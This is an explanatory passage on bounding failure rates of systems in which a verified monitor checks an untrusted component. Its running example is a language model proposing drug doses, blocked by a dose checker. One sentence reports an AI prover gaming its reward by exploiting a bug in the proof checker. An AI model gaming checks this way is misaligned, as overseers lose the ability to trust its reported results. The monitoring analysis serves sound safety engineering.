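The system can fail only in the bottom right cell, so:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

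The inequality comes from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication requires B's imperfection to be independent of whether A fails on this particular use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, justify this with two urns. One holds every situation A might face, and the other holds every program B's developers might have written. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

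Multiplying two pfds in the same way would be wrong, because some cases are hard for both channels. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are for patients on dialysis, and each channel gets 10% of these wrong and everything else right. Each channel then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and the product of the two is 1 in a million. But if the channels fail independently among the dialysis patients, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all prescriptions, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product.

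The correct formula for two pfds has an extra term, the covariance, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both channels. Assessors rarely know the covariance, but they don't need it for the bound with a pnp, because that bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every case A gets wrong. In the dialysis example, B certainly has a fault, so its pnp is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000. This is a conservative estimate, ten times the true figure.

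### A language model behind a dose checker

Suppose a language model proposes doses, and a small verified program checks each one against the patient's limit. If a dose exceeds it, the program blocks the dose and sends the prescription to a pharmacist. This design follows the advice in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) to treat AI components as untrusted and check them from outside while they run. The paper argues that no one can assure a system built around a language model without such checks.

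If the language model proposes a dangerous overdose once in 1,000 prescriptions and the checker has a pnp of 0.05, then:

pfd ≤ 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

The average risk is therefore at most 5 in 100,000, or 50 dangerous doses per million prescriptions. However, a hospital that installs the checker is unlikely to see a number close to 50. There is a 95% chance that the checker is perfect and no overdose gets through, and a 5% chance that it has a fault that could let through as many as 1,000. Monitoring remains valuable because it allows the hospital to stop using a faulty checker after the first few overdoses.

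The estimate covers only overdoses. A dose too small to treat an infection would pass the checker, so the hospital needs a separate estimate for underdoses. The calculation also assumes that blocking a dose is safe, which may be false for a patient who needs the drug within minutes. The 1 in 1,000 figure must come from prescriptions like those the hospital will handle.

### Mistakes that both channels share

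The bound fails if one mistake affects both channels. Suppose a dose limit applies to any 60-minute period, but the hospital's written policy describes it as a limit per clock hour. If developers use that policy both to instruct the language model and to write the checker's rule, the model may propose a full dose just before the hour and another just after it, and the checker will allow both.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. If testers use the same policy to decide which answers are right, they will count these doses as correct, and the language model's measured pfd will be too low.

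Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared mistakes with another number, C, the probability that one exists. They assume, again pessimistically, that the system then fails on every use:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

The table applies this to the dose checker.

| Chance of a shared mistake, C | Bound on the system's pfd | Maximum average per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 50 |
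| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00006 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00105 | 1,050 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01005 | 10,050 |

Once C reaches 1 in 1,000, it accounts for almost all of the estimated risk, and a better proof of the checker would make little difference. A real misreading would probably affect only some patients, but even a 1% chance of one that affects 2% of prescriptions adds an average of 200 dangerous doses per million, four times the original 50.

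British nuclear assessors guard against overconfidence with a claim limit, the lowest estimate they will accept. For mistakes common to several channels, the recommended limit is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby use that value for C in their example, with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for A and a pnp of 1 in 100 for B. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

A hospital would struggle to justify such a low value for C. About 6% of the expert-reviewed specifications that Xie and colleagues tested accepted a wrong output. Those errors were in formal specifications, not in requirements shared by two channels, but they show how often errors can remain after expert review.

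An error in shared data can have the same effect as a shared misreading. If a nurse enters a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, both the language model and the checker will use more than twice the patient's real weight.

An Airbus A340 had a fuel emergency of this kind over Europe on February 8, 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one rated healthier controlled the pumps. A fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The designers' flawed test of a computer's health had therefore disabled both the pumps and the backup alarm, which Littlewood and Rushby describe as essentially a common-cause failure.

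Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules from the whole system's safety goals rather than from the requirements of the component it monitors. On the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier. Similarly, a hospital could ask a pharmacist to write the checker's limits from a drug reference, without seeing the language model's instructions.

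If AI writes the checker, it should not be the same AI that proposes the doses. A telecom engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) compares this to the rule that developers should not test their own code. Separate systems can still share a mistake if both start from the same faulty policy.

### False alarms

A checker that blocked every dose would never let an overdose through, but it would be useless. An assessor therefore needs a separate pnp for false alarms, p_F, which is the chance that the checker has a fault that blocks safe doses. If a checker with such a fault would wrongly block a share f of prescriptions, the average false-alarm rate is f × p_F.

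With p_F = 0.05 and f = 0.02, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 per million prescriptions. The language model's accuracy doesn't reduce this number, since a faulty checker can block a dose however good the model is. If each false alarm costs $20 of a pharmacist's time, the total is only $20,000. False alarms do much more harm if a patient in severe pain has to wait, or if staff get so used to them that they start overriding real alarms.

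On May 12, 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor that checked whether the aircraft's data were plausible had considered this impossible, so the monitor treated the data as faulty and triggered a reset.

The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, but its rule was a poor indicator of faulty data, so a proof of its software would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a rule matches the danger it stands for varies from case to case, so assessors should measure the match as a reliability and not include it in the pnp. For example, a 10 mg limit suits some patients better than others.

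### What can go wrong in the proof

To assign a pnp, an assessor has to consider how a verified program could still be imperfect. Rushby lists the hazards and suggests how much weight each deserves.

| Hazard | Possible remedy | Suggested weight |
|---|---|---|
| People misunderstood the requirement or its assumptions | Review of the whole system's safety | Not counted here |
| The formal statements contradict one another | Show that something satisfies all of them | None, since this remedy removes the hazard |
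| The formal statements are consistent but wrong | Test their consequences, or run the specification | Largest, about 1 in 10,000 after thorough checks |
| The proof leaves gaps, such as between the design and the running code | Test the complete system | Second, also about 1 in 10,000 |
| The verification tool accepts a false theorem | Use a small kernel or several independent checkers | Smallest, 1 in 100,000 or less |

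Rushby considers misunderstood requirements the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. The pnp in this table excludes them because they would cast doubt on the whole system, including the part without a proof. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, places them in C instead. An assessor who uses this pnp without C therefore leaves out the most common problem.

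The weights come from Rushby's personal experience, and the figures are for a small, simple program that has passed every suitable check. Rushby reports that other people found flaws in some of his specifications, but none invalidated a theorem. A pnp of 1 in 10,000 would cut the dose checker's bound from 50 dangerous doses per million to 0.1. The error rate of about 6% that Xie and colleagues found is a better starting point for a hospital whose specifications have had ordinary expert review. Competition problems differ from dose limits, though, and a single limit may be easier to specify.

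The low weight given to faulty tools may also need revising. Rushby knew of no case in which a major verification tool had accepted a false theorem that then caused trouble elsewhere. But a person who writes a proof is usually trying to establish something true, while an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof may come to rely on a bug in the checker, like the Lean bug behind some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs. Checking the finished proof with a second, independent program greatly reduces this risk.

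The hazards resemble those James Fetzer raised in his 1988 objections to program proofs. Rushby accepts that they are real but thinks a project team only needs to reduce them to a level that fits the risk it is willing to take.

### Evidence for a pnp

The most direct evidence would be a record of similar programs. If a team has built 59 checkers with the same methods and none has been found to have a critical fault, it can claim with 95% confidence that its pnp is below 0.05, by the same formula that applies to tests. This assumes that the new checker comes from the same population as the earlier ones and that any fault in those would have come to light. Supporting a pnp of 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 checkers, which no team has.

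Without such a record, an assessor can estimate each doubt separately and add them up. For the dose checker, this might be 3% for a wrong formula, 1.5% for gaps in the proof and 0.5% for everything else, for a total of 5%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this kind of "sum of doubts" method as rough and relatively pessimistic, but suitable for small arguments in which confidence is high. Before calculating anything, assessors check whether the argument is sound.

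Passing many tests can be weak evidence that a checker is perfect, because its faults may be very rare. Suppose an assessor gives the checker a 5% chance of being imperfect and it then passes 1,000 tests. If a faulty checker would fail once in 100 uses, the chance of a fault drops to about 2 in a million. If it would fail only once in a million uses, the chance stays at almost exactly 5%. A single failure shows that the checker is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the channel must then be replaced entirely.

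Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating very rare faults as acceptable. They call a program "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is below some tiny number ε. A reactor's protection system might have to act twice a year for 50 years, or 100 times in all. With ε = 1 in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99% chance of never failing in that time. If p_B is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

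P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The extra term covers the failures a quasi-perfect B might still have. In return, tests can now lower p_B. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, ε is 1 in a million, and the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor also starts with 95% confidence that at least 90% of programs developed like B are perfect.

| Tests that B passes without a failure | Bound on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect | Bound on the system's pfd, per million uses |
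|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0 |

(The assessor can be at least 85% confident in each bound on the system's pfd.)

The first 1,000 tests halve the risk by ruling out programs that fail fairly often. After that, the risk falls slowly until the number of tests is well above a million, by which point even a program that fails once in a million uses would probably have failed. If the assessor is confident only that at least 22% of such programs are perfect, the bound after 100,000 tests rises from 3.5 to 74 per million. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on what the assessor believed before testing.

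### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Bayesian methods normally require an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is before testing begins, which few people can honestly do. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. It then calculates the least favorable result consistent with those beliefs.

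This caution can require many more tests. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 uses correctly. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, about 4,600 tests without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad kept the same total probability for each of three ranges of failure rate, but assumed the worst about how it was spread within each range. The program then needed between 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where the ranges were divided.

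One failure during testing raises the total number of tests needed to about 9,200 with the ordinary method and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative one. For some choices of range, no number of later successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad consider this reasonable because the assessor has not provided enough evidence to rule out the possibility that the program is very unreliable.

Conservative methods can also allow for tests that are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add a second unknown, the chance that one failure immediately follows another. If that chance is 100%, every test has the same result as the first, so 10,000 successes are no better evidence than one. An assessor who doubts independence even slightly must give this possibility some weight. Salako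 and Zhao find that ignoring this possibility can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

A skeptic can object that this mathematics starts from someone's opinion. An example from Zhao and colleagues illustrates the objection, although they use it for a different purpose. An assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that B has less than a 1% chance of not being quasi-perfect. The worst-case average pfd for the system is about 5%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the two figures can't exceed 1 in 1,000 and 10% respectively, the bound falls to about 5 in a million, a nearly ten-thousandfold improvement with no new tests or proofs.

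Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing a pnp, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose. The keynote text *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) observes that software engineers still have no systematic understanding of the relative merits of different ways to gain confidence in a system. Without that understanding, nobody can say how far a proof, a review or a month of testing should lower a pnp.

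The objection is strong against reporting a figure such as 0.00005 as if it were a measurement, but weaker against using the formula to find out which assumptions matter. Suppose the hospital's target is one dangerous dose in 10,000. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.05, the target holds only if C is below about 5 in 100,000. Even if the checker were certainly perfect, C could be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for the target to hold. The hospital can see that its evidence is far too weak to support that claim without knowing C exactly. It would do better to spend its money on an independent reading of the requirement and on monitoring what happens to patients than on a more detailed proof.

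### What regulators ask for

Aviation authorities already accept complicated systems paired with simple monitors. Littlewood and Rushby note that, under the industry's guidelines, a function that needs the highest level of assurance can use a main channel built to a level two steps lower, as long as its monitor meets the highest level.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C (which replaced DO-178B), covers the proof itself. It allows developers to use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. If they translate a requirement into a formal notation, they must show that the formal version is a conservative representation of the original, so it cannot demand less than the original does. They must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and still run some tests on the target computer. A separate system-level process addresses whether the original requirement is right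 for the aircraft.

When manufacturers validate the software in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to confirm that the specifications meet users' needs and the device's intended use. A manufacturer that proves a pump obeys its dose limit must therefore also show that the limit suits the patients who will use the pump.

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency decides. One criterion is that the software should enable clinicians "to independently review the basis for the recommendations" so that they don't rely primarily on the software (quoted in Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The guidance is not legally binding (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital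 Health Final Guidance Documents*, 2026), but it describes the agency's current thinking.

A proof does little to meet that criterion, because a doctor can't review thousands of lines of Lean. A readable rule, shown next to the guideline it came from and the patient data it used, would help much more and would give the doctor a chance to notice a mistranslation. The dose checker in the example probably would not qualify for the exemption in any case, because it blocks doses itself instead of only advising a clinician.

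Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the day after the FDA issued this guidance, it withdrew another on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself a medical device. The withdrawn guidance had asked developers to show that the software's output was validly associated with the patient's condition. Whether that association is valid is a question about the requirement itself, and a hospital still needs it answered before relying on a proof.
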